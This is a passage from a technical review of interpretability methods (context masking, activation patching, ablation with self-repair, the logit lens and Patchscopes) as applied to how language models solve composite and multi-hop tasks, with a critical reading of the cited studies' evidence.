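The simplest interpretation of a masking experiment assumes that hiding the examples leaves everything else unchanged. This assumption, which might be called pure deletion, is the reverse of Donders's pure insertion. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) states it explicitly. The paper hides one special token instead of a set of examples, in some experiments from a chosen layer onwards, and describes the mask as removing that token's influence "while leaving all other computation intact". *Back to the Question* (2026) says that under a similar mask, the model's parameters and all other attention connections "remain unchanged".

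This is true of the parameters but not of what the model computes with them. The weights after the softmax must still add up to 1, so the attention that the mask blocks goes to other tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the examples, 30% to the query word and 10% to the first token of the prompt, masking the examples raises the last two to 75% and 25%, so the head takes two and a half times as much from the query word. The vector that the layers above receive therefore lacks later information from the examples and also contains more than normal from the other tokens.

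*METER* (2026) describes setting the blocked entries of the attention matrix to zero. If the other weights are not rescaled, the head adds less than usual to the residual stream. Both kinds of mask therefore have effects beyond removing the examples.

The mask can also remove processes that work against the right answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models often answered as if the "not" were absent. The researchers then restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each position could attend only to itself and the first token. With the best starting layer for each model, accuracy on negated sentences rose in all six, including from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B.

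A model with less access to its prompt should normally do worse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had processed the negation correctly, but attention heads in later layers then promoted the wrong answer. If so, a mask can change the model's answer by switching off a competing process. The same could happen with "slow" and "Slow", although nobody has shown that it does.

Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to think that such masks are fairly mild. In their six models, the last position already directed an average of between 64% and 80% of its attention to itself and the first token. Earlier research had suggested that heads with no particular function to perform attend to the first token by default. A head that can no longer attend to the examples could do the same, provided that the mask doesn't also hide the first token.

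Experiments that remove parts of a network give further reason to doubt pure deletion. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) notes that later components can also do worse after a removal. These findings don't necessarily mean that a network reacts to damage.

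Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened the few neurons that carried much of a model's verdict on whether a statement was true. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion. Many of these had been counteracting the verdict, and did so less as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that each component was applying the same rule to a different input. This fits Sternberg's distinction between an operation and the material it works on. Masking the examples may likewise change everything the later operations produce without changing the operations themselves.

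Hiding the examples up to a given layer, instead of from that layer onwards, could provide a check. *Progressive Cramming* masks in both directions. *METER* blocked the path from the evidence in a question to the answer options in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B, and accuracy on one kind of question fell from 83% to 58%, so later access did not fully make up for the loss. If a model reads the antonym rule around layer 12 and the capitalisation rule around layer 16, hiding the examples up to layer 14 should damage the antonym but spare the capitalisation. If the model still answered "Slow", it could read the antonym rule later than the X-shaped curves suggest.

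### From single words to long answers

Yang and colleagues also tried masking on TRACE, a test of how well models follow complex instructions. A TRACE prompt describes a task, such as introducing Beijing, and then lists constraints, such as writing the answer in JSON, a structured data format. They used 69 prompts, each with constraints on output format, what to include, and tone and style. For each layer in turn, they hid only the constraints from that layer onwards and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write answers. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, scored how well each answer met each constraint, from 0 to 10.

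Scores for output format rose sharply as the start of the mask moved from layer 17 to layer 20. Scores for the other two kinds of constraint rose more gradually. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns different kinds of constraint at different depths, and count this as support for sequential learning.

But the constraints in TRACE are not steps in a composite task. In the "Slow" example, capitalisation applies to the result of the antonym search, whereas a friendly tone does not need the result of JSON formatting. Different depths would therefore not imply that one operation follows another. Formats are also close to all-or-nothing, while an answer can be more or less friendly, so the difference between the sharp and gradual curves may partly reflect what the scores measure.

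Long answers add another complication, because the layers below the mask can read the constraints again each time the model writes a token. The model can also read what it has already written, so if it starts with an opening brace, it is likely to continue in JSON whatever the mask hides. A small difference in how often the first token is right could therefore produce a large difference in the score.

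Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from mid-sized open models and may not hold for the largest ones. They also think their choice of tasks helped produce the X-shaped curves, because the two subtasks usually differ clearly in type, such as recalling a fact and changing its spelling. Masking might not separate subtasks that are more numerous or more similar. They note that closely related constraints in TRACE were already more intertwined. The paper appeared in November 2025, and no direct replication or critique of the curves seems to have followed.

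Studies of longer outputs suggest that some of the order may run along the text rather than up through the layers. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger code-writing model, on tasks with several conditions joined by "and" or "or". When the model reached the joining word, a set of 250 attention heads attended to the part of the instructions still to be done. Replacing what these heads read with material from another prompt made the model write the other prompt's condition. The same heads did this for successive parts of the task, so the parts were read one after another along the text but at the same depth in the network. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) likewise found that models form the representations that can drive an answer only when they are needed, rather than steadily refining one overall representation of the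 task over the course of a prompt.

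## Moving activations between tasks, and removing components

Unlike context masking, which removes information from a network, activation patching adds information by copying an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves an activation, such as the vector at the last position after layer 14. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, the target, and replaces the activation at the same position and layer with the saved one, which the later layers then process. If the answer changes towards what the source prompt requires, the saved activation contained information that those layers can use.

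### One vector for a whole task

The patching experiments on composite tasks build on two papers from 2023, both of which found that a single vector can make a model perform a task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They wanted a vector that represented the task and not the answer, so they ended the source prompt with a different word, "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow after some layer L. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The layers above L had no examples to attend to, much as if a context mask had hidden them.

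Hendel and colleagues tried this with seven models on 18 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms and naming capital cities. They chose L on a separate set of prompts. The patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples, whereas models with neither examples nor a vector reached 10–20%. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list, but the vector came from prompts about picking the first, and the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

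Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They shuffled the outputs in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent rule. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They took the ten heads with the largest effects, out of 448 in GPT-J, and added up their average outputs to form a "function vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations on prompts without examples raised mean accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding it in a late layer had almost no effect, so the vector seems to trigger processing in later layers.

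Todd and colleagues also tried to build vectors for composite tasks by arithmetic. For the task of naming the capital of the last country in a list, they took the vector for naming the capital of the first country, added the vector for copying the last item and subtracted the vector for copying the first. This works if switching from "first" to "last" changes the vector in the same way in both tasks. Taylor's test checks for the same kind of equality in reaction times. In GPT-J, only some composite tasks could be built from simpler ones this way. The sum produced the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector taken directly from prompts for the composite task and 32% for a prompt with ten examples. But when the task was to translate the last word into French, the sum was right only 6% of the time, compared with 16% for the direct vector and 45% for the prompt with examples.

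How models form these vectors is still unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

### Cross-task patching

Yang and colleagues asked whether a vector from a composite task contains that task's subtasks. They ran a model on 100 prompts for a composite task, such as finding an antonym and capitalising it, and averaged the vectors from the last position at each layer. Averaging should preserve the task, which the prompts share, and remove most of what is specific to any one query word.

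They then gave the model 500 prompts for one of the subtasks, without examples. In the antonym subtask, for instance, the model saw a word that had not appeared in the composite prompts and had to answer with its antonym in lower case. For each layer in turn, they replaced the vector at the last position with the average vector from that layer and measured accuracy. The result is a score called subtask vector strength:

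strength = (P − Z) / (E − Z).

Z is the model's accuracy on the subtask without examples, E is its accuracy with examples, and P is its accuracy with the patch at whichever layer works best. If a model gets 10% right without examples, 90% with them and 82% with the best patch, the strength is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.9. A strength of 0 means the patch did not help, and a strength of 1 means it helped as much as the examples.

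For six tasks, Llama-3.1-8B had these scores:

| Composite task | First subtask | Second subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then translate into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item of a list, then capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective in a list, then antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item of a list, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

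The mean of these twelve scores is 0.66. Over all 15 tasks it is about 0.60, and for the other three models it is between 0.48 and 0.57. The mean is a poor summary of the individual scores, because in every one of the 15 tasks Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.88 on one subtask and at most 0.49 on the other.

The high scores are good evidence that the vector contains usable information about a subtask. The patch overwrites all the information accumulated at the last position up to that layer, and the model still has to find the antonym of a word that was not in the composite prompts. With a strength of 0.92, the vector gets the model to do this nearly as well as five examples do.

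### Why one subtask transfers and the other does not

Yang and colleagues suggest that the scores may be uneven because some types of subtask transfer poorly, or because the model applies the second subtask in a way that is entangled with the result of the first. The type of subtask can't be the whole explanation, because capitalising a word scored 0.24 after an antonym search and 0.99 after picking the last item of a list.

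Yang and colleagues do not discuss a simpler explanation for the tasks that begin with a list, which is that the vector may carry the composite task as a whole. In the first-letter subtask, the prompt contains a single word, such as "hoop". The last item of a one-item list is the item itself, so a model that carries out the whole composite task will answer "h", which is correct. In the last-item subtask, the prompt is a list such as "spicy, cowardly, hoop" and the correct answer is "hoop", but the model will again answer "h". An undivided task vector would therefore score near 1 on the first-letter subtask and near 0 on the last-item subtask.

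The scores for all six list tasks show this tendency in all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the second subtask scored between 0.94 and 1.01 and the first between 0.03 and 0.44. The first subtask's score is evidence of a separate subtask only to the extent that it is clearly above zero. Counting the wrong answers would help, because if the model mostly answered "h" when it should have answered "hoop", it was doing the whole task.

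The other nine tasks begin with a single item, and their high scores are harder to dismiss. A vector for the whole task would make the model answer "Slow" to "fast", which is wrong for both the antonym subtask ("slow") and the capitalising subtask ("Fast"). If the scoring distinguishes capitals, a strength of 0.92 means that at some layer the vector makes the model find antonyms without capitalising them. We would expect this if the antonym rule reached the last position before the capitalising rule.

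The strength score can't confirm that order, because it is calculated from the best layer for each subtask without recording which layer that was. The scores of 0.92 and 0.24 would be the same if the antonym patch worked best at layer 12 and the capitalising patch at layer 18, or the other way round. Accuracy at each layer would be more informative. Choosing the best of about 30 layers on the same prompts used to compute the score also inflates it slightly, because an accuracy near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

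### From a composite task to a simple one

Cross-task patching is a form of task comparison. To conclude that the vector contains the composite task's antonym step, a researcher must again assume pure insertion, in this case that finding an antonym is the same operation whether or not capitalising follows. The patch shows that the vector can start an antonym search in a simple task, but the model might use the same vector differently during the composite task.

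Low scores are even more ambiguous. The score of 0.24 could mean that the average vector contains little information about capitals. The vector could also contain that information, but the antonym rule could override it, so that the model answers "slow" or "Slow" instead of "Fast". Or the model could produce the capital letter in the composite task by favouring capitalised words in general, which would not help it copy the query word and capitalise its first letter.

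Results also depend on how the patching is done. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses activation patching as the reference for checking faster approximations, but notes that it is sensitive to nonlinearities and design decisions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes ten steps for auditing a patching experiment, including confirming that the altered input is of a kind the model normally receives, repeating the analysis with other measures and prompts, and looking for redundant components. An activation averaged over 100 prompts might fail the first check, because no single prompt produces exactly that vector.

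Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and four models, and some results differed between models. The vector for finding an antonym and capitalising it scored 0.92 on antonyms in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.26 in Mistral-7B. We can't tell from the score whether Mistral-7B represents the task differently or its average vector just works less well as a replacement.

### Removing a component that has a backup

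A patch can show that an activation is enough to produce some behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on a component, researchers remove the component, which is called ablation. They may set its output to zero or replace it with the component's average output over many prompts or its output from an unrelated prompt. The last option is activation patching with a deliberately uninformative source.

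In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used ablation and patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They described a circuit, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, that finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other. Three of these heads, called name-mover heads, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

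Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". They expected it to collapse without the name movers, but removing all three lowered it by only 5% because other heads took over. They called the eight heads with the largest influence after the removal backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. A researcher who had only the 5% figure might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

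McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in *The Hydra Effect*. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts, and removed one layer's attention or MLP block at a time. For each block, they compared its direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the answer, with its total effect, which is how much that score changes when the block is removed and everything after it can respond. When they removed a block in the middle layers, later blocks made up for about 70% of the loss. If such a block directly contributes 2 units to the score, removing it would lower the score by about 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the source of backups.

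In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and tested several families of models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the drop expected from the head's direct effect and the drop that occurs. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it causes a drop of 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

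Normalisation produces part of the repair, even if no other component changes its output. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the answer's score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if the divisor also falls by about 2%, the score rises to about 14.8, so the loss is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of self-repair, though they regard the figure as rough.

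### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on true and false statements suggest that the later components are already active in the intact model, not active only after damage. Of the 68 later components that changed in proportion to the weakened signal, 52 were counterweights, which already worked against the verdict in the intact model, and 16 reinforced it. A proportional rule fitted to three strengths of the signal also predicted the components' contributions at intermediate strengths, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

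They report that the rule also holds for seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit, all of them counterweights. An earlier paper, *Copy Suppression* (2023), attributes 39% of the self-repair in that circuit to two heads that normally make the name a less likely output. It also finds that the backup heads work in a qualitatively different way, so counterweights may explain only part of the self-repair in that circuit.

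Layers often correct each other in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The next layer opposed a contribution more strongly when they doubled it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something in the same direction as what was missing, especially early in the network. But GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

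This distinction affects how to interpret a small drop in the score when a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 unit to the score and a later component always cancels 70% of whatever the head adds. The head's net contribution is 0.3, and removing it lowers the score by 0.3, so the ablation correctly measures how much the score depends on the head. If a backup instead acts only when the head is gone, the same small drop would understate how much the head normally contributes.

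### Removing two components at once

Removing components singly and together can distinguish these cases. Here are invented logit differences for a head A and a head B that backs it up:

| | B intact | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A removed | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Removing A alone causes a loss of 0.2, removing B alone causes none, and removing both causes a loss of 2.5. The interaction is the amount by which the joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses, 2.5 − (0.2 + 0) = 2.3, which is almost all of the joint loss.

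Other relations between A and B leave different patterns:

| Relation | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B backs up A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| B counteracts A | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| The answer needs both | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Each adds its own share | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

A counterweight also produces a positive interaction, but removing it alone improves the answer, while removing a dormant backup alone changes nothing.

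The lower two rows might surprise readers of the reaction-time literature, in which the delays from two successive stages add. If a network has to find an antonym and then capitalise it to answer "Slow", removing either operation ruins the answer, and removing both does little further harm. Successive stages would therefore interact strongly, while additive effects would suggest two components that contribute side by side. The third row doesn't show which operation comes first, or even that they happen at different times, because an answer can equally depend on two parallel processes.

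The choice of measure matters here as it does for reaction times. Suppose components A and B contribute 1.0 and 0.5 to a logit difference, and the rest of the model contributes −0.3, for a total of 1.2. Removing A leaves 0.2, removing B leaves 0.7, and removing both leaves −0.3. The effects on the logit difference are additive, but the model still answers correctly when either component is removed and fails only when both are. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the two components back each other up.

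Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did such joint removals on the GPT-2 circuit. In their version, the intact logit difference was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals, which is an interaction in the direction of the first row.

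*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports a different pattern in a model trained on biological data about individual cells. Removing two related features together had less effect than the sum of the single removals. The median ratio of the joint effect to that sum was 0.74, and none of 20 pairs had a joint effect greater than the sum.

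### Measuring the compensation

Rushing and Nanda write that self-repair makes ablation "an unreliable tool", but they also partly defend its use in tracing circuits. Tracing a circuit only requires deciding which components belong in it, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when self-repair hides half of their effect. This defence is weaker for borderline components, and it fails where the repair is complete.

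A better reply is that researchers can measure compensation in a network. After brain damage, other regions may change, and there may be no earlier recording to compare them with. In a network, a researcher can save every later activation with and without the removal and see which ones changed. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later blocks. A researcher can also hold the later components at their original values during the removal so that they can't respond, although this may put the network into a state that no prompt would produce.

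Gong and colleagues used joint removal to search for backups. They measured the importance of every head other than the name movers, first in the intact network and then with the name movers removed. They treated heads whose importance grew as candidate backups. By this measure, a randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. For the best score that used only the intact network, the figure was 67%. This is unsurprising, since a head that does nothing until another fails looks the same as a useless one in the intact network.

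They also checked whether any equally severe damage would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing these sets identified the backups only 40% of the time by the same measure, worse than guessing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a similar control in an image model. Instead of removing a block, it applied a disturbance of the same size that was unrelated to what the block computed. There too, compensation depended on the content that was removed.

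Gong and colleagues' method for measuring compensation needs a set of components to start from, so it can't find two backups for a head that nobody has identified. Checking every combination is impractical, since even the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit form about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues searched for combinations that would expose gaps in their circuit. Random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed little, but a targeted search found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The largest discrepancy was 87% of the original logit difference.

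Compensation makes it especially hard to show that two operations are separately modifiable in Sternberg's sense. Suppose that removing some heads in layer 12 ruined the antonym but left the capital letter intact. This would look like selective influence, but the heads might also contribute to capitalising and have a backup for that operation only. The experimenter would have to remove them again and check whether any other head had become more important for the capital letter.

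## Reading intermediate answers from the layers

Researchers look for intermediate answers directly by converting the vectors of the middle layers into words. Context masking and cross-task patching do not show "slow" appearing inside the network before it produces "Slow".

### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding only to the last layer's vector, to give each token its score, or logit. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied it to the earlier layers too and reported, in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, that the resulting predictions made intuitive sense. This method is the logit lens. If h(l) is the vector after layer l and W is the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

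p(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l))),

where norm is a normalisation like the one before the real output. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers.

The method can work because every block adds to the same running sum. If layer 15 adds something that favours "slow", applying the unembedding after any later layer can reveal it, unless another block cancels it. But training only requires the last layer's vector to be in a form that suits the unembedding. Middle layers may pass information to one another in some other form, and the lens will then miss it or give a misleading result.

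Researchers usually summarise the output of the lens by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by a word's place in the ranking of all tokens. A word in first place scores 1, one in second place 0.5 and one in fiftieth place 0.02. Here are invented values for the prompt that ends with "fast":

| Layer | Logit of "slow" | Logit of "Slow" | Reciprocal rank of "slow" | Reciprocal rank of "Slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
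| 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 14 | 17 | 0.5 | 1 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average, over many prompts, of one divided by the word's rank. A mean of about 0.5 is ambiguous, because the word could rank second on every prompt, or first on half of them and very low on the rest.

### An intermediate answer that rises and falls

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to test their second claim, that models carry out subtasks one after the other. They decoded the vector at the last position after every layer, and also the output of each attention and MLP block. The intermediate answer had its highest mean reciprocal rank in the middle layers, and the final answer then overtook it. In their main illustration, Llama-3.1-8B has to name a country's capital in lower case, so "France" gives "paris".

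The fall of the intermediate answer is weaker evidence than its rise. Only one token can rank first, so once the final answer does, the intermediate answer's reciprocal rank can be at most 0.5. In the table above, the reciprocal rank of "slow" halves between layers 18 and 24 even though its logit increases, because the logit of "Slow" increases more. A fall far below 0.5 would mean that several other tokens had also moved ahead, which is harder to explain by the rise of the final answer alone.

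The rise is hard to interpret when the two answers differ only in letter case. "Paris" is the usual spelling, so a vector that represents the city will probably favour "Paris" over "paris" whatever the model is about to write. Finding "Paris" in the middle layers suggests that the network identified the city before it determined the spelling, but doesn't show that a later operation converted the word "Paris" to lower case.

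A simple mechanism can produce this pattern. Suppose that by layer 12 the network has added 10 to the logit of "Paris" and 8 to that of "paris", and that every layer also adds 0.1 to the logits of all lower-case words. "Paris" then stays ahead until the two tie at layer 20, and "paris" leads from layer 21. The preference for lower case had been growing since the first layer and never used the capital city as its input.

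The translation tasks have a milder form of the same problem. A Northeastern University course page on interpretability discusses models that seem to pass through English when neither the input nor the output is English. It warns that the unembedding was trained mostly on English text and might turn almost any vector into English words. If a vector represents the idea of Peru in no particular language, the lens could still show "Peru" before "Pérou".

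In the remaining six tasks, which begin with a list, the intermediate answer is already in the prompt, so the model may have copied it to the last position for other reasons. None of the 15 tasks therefore has an intermediate answer that is both absent from the prompt and different in meaning from the final answer. Questions that link two facts do have such an intermediate answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands, a model that works in steps must first identify the country, which is in neither the question nor the final answer.

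### Step by step or directly

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, decoded the layers of language models on 18 composite tasks, many of them of this kind. One task was to give the birth year of a film's director, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and did not name either step. The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

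Depending on the task, the model failed on 20 to 100% of the composite questions for which it could answer both steps separately. Larger models did better, but Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters still failed on 39% of such questions across four tasks. To study how the model succeeds, Khandelwal and Pavlick kept only the questions where it got both steps and the composite answer right. Twelve tasks had at least ten of these questions.

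At each layer, they took the intermediate value's highest reciprocal rank at any position from the query onwards. When the task was to find an antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish word. With films, the lens did not detect the director before the birth year. Even tasks with the same structure could differ. When the model had to add a number and double the result, the intermediate number's detectability depended on whether the model was adding 10 or 100.

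Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model has two mechanisms, one that computes the intermediate value and one that goes directly from input to answer. They scored each question by the highest reciprocal rank of its intermediate value across the layers. Few questions scored in the middle, with about 82% either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

Most of that percentage could come from how the score is calculated, so it is weaker evidence of two mechanisms than it seems. A score of at least 0.5 means first or second place, and a score below 0.1 means eleventh place or lower. In a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, only places 3 to 10 lie in between. If the best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 89% of questions would still fall into one of the two groups. The differences between tasks are better evidence, since nearly every antonym question had a high score and nearly every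 film question had a low one.

The way the lens handles names could explain some of that difference. It scores single tokens, so Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each value by its first token. For Martin Scorsese this would be "Martin" or part of it, and the lens may not score that token highly even when the vector identifies the director. Most antonyms are short, common words, which should be easier to detect with the lens.

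They also looked for a property that predicts which tasks the model solves directly. Tokens have one vector at the embedding and another at the unembedding. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift v that would turn the embedding of an input x into the unembedding vector of its answer y:

embedding(x) + v ≈ unembedding(y).

They fitted v on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better a single shift worked for a task, the weaker the signs of an intermediate value, with an r² of 0.65 across tasks. In four other models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75. A model could plausibly solve a task directly when one shift works well because it has, in effect, a single operation for the whole task.

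This is a correlation over about a dozen tasks, and the shift might partly measure something else. Birth years probably have similar vectors, so one shift could land near all of them without helping to pick the right year. The correlation also fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a different decoding method.

The presence of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy, accounting for 22% of its variation across tasks. The intermediate answer was often detectable even when the model got the composite answer wrong, so producing it does not ensure that the second step will work.

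### Patchscopes

The other decoding method is a Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses the model itself to translate a vector into words. A researcher saves the vector at some position and layer while the model processes a question, then runs the model on a second prompt that ends with a placeholder, such as short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by "x". The researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one, and the model continues the pattern by naming and describing whatever the vector represents.

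Unlike the logit lens, a Patchscope can produce names that span several tokens, and it often works in earlier layers. However, the second run processes the vector further. If the vector identifies the Eiffel Tower, the model may well write that it is a tower in France. The researcher would then find "France" in the output even if the first run had not yet retrieved the country. A Patchscope therefore detects what the model can work out from a vector, which may be more than the vector already contains.

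### Final answers that appear first

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on longer chains of facts. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on questions with two, three or four steps, or hops, from the MQuAKE benchmark. They analysed the questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and at each step. There were 1,214 of these for Llama3 but only 408 for GPT-J, of which 42 had four hops.

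If the model works through the hops in order, each bridge entity (an intermediate answer in the chain) should become decodable before the entities that depend on it. Liu and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a Patchscope produced each entity. They did this at the last token of the subject, such as the name of the landmark in the question, and at the last token of the whole question. The average layers were:

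| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama3 | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama3 | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama3 | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

When Llama3 answers four-hop questions, the final answer appears more than a layer before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They say that it does not occur in two-hop questions and grows stronger with more hops. This may explain why earlier studies, which mostly used two-hop questions, found the expected order.

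Only one of the six rows is inverted in these averages, but the results for individual questions give more support to the claim that inversion grows with the number of hops. Among Llama3's questions where both entities were decodable, the final answer came strictly first in 37% of those with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four. Inversion is therefore common in two-hop questions too, although the average doesn't show it.

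The comparison is meaningful even though it is between different token positions, because a layer can use only what lower layers have produced. If the answer really is available at the end of the question after layer 4, the model can't have derived it from a bridge entity that first became available at the subject after layer 5. But the earliest layer where the entity can be decoded may not be the layer where it became available.

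This kind of measure is especially sensitive to noise, because a single accidental hit can lower the earliest layer recorded. In the first few layers, vectors contain little information about the question's meaning, and a Patchscope may output the name of some common country or city. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure three times per question, which gives 30 outputs over the first ten layers. If each output independently had a 2% chance of naming the right entity by accident, the chance of at least one false hit in those layers would be 45%. False hits would make final answers that are common names seem to appear early.

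Liu and colleagues tried to filter out such outputs. They measured how similar in meaning each output was to the question and discarded the 90% that were least similar, either across all the questions or separately for each one. For Llama3's four-hop questions, the gap between the first bridge entity and the final answer shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with the first filter and 0.78 with the second. The inversion remained, though barely with the first filter. The filters may also miss the most troublesome errors, since a randomly chosen country is quite similar in meaning to a question about countries.

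Liu and colleagues propose that the inversion occurs because the model's early MLP blocks recall many facts that are likely in the context, including possible final answers, and attention in later layers extracts the relevant one. A question that mentions an author, a country and a capital makes certain cities likely before the model has identified the country. On this account, the model does not work through the hops one by one, and the expected order in two-hop questions is just the most probable pattern of recall.

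To test whether the early recall affects the answer, they added random noise to the subject's embedding, copied activations from this noisy run into a normal run one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, the probability fell more when they replaced activations in early layers at the end of the question than when they replaced those at the subject, especially with more hops. In Llama3, it fell much less. Llama3 is the model whose averages show the inversion, so its early answers may be readable without having much influence.

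### Replacing the intermediate answer

To test an ordered account more directly than by decoding alone, a researcher can change the intermediate answer and check whether the final answer changes to match.

In an early study, *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on two-hop questions and found that models resolve the two hops at different layers and token positions, with the bridge entity resolved early. Copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones corrected some wrong answers, which they took to mean that the model had sometimes resolved the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to use it. Liu and colleagues reply that the copying might only strengthen early recall of the final answer, so the result fits both accounts.

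In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's intermediate answer. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". To find the intermediate steps, they trained a more interpretable model to imitate Haiku's MLP blocks with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

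When they also suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features that prepare the model to name a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the capital-naming features and left "Texas" almost unaffected. The model therefore used Texas to reach Austin, though the analysis also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues stress that their examples are successes, and that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

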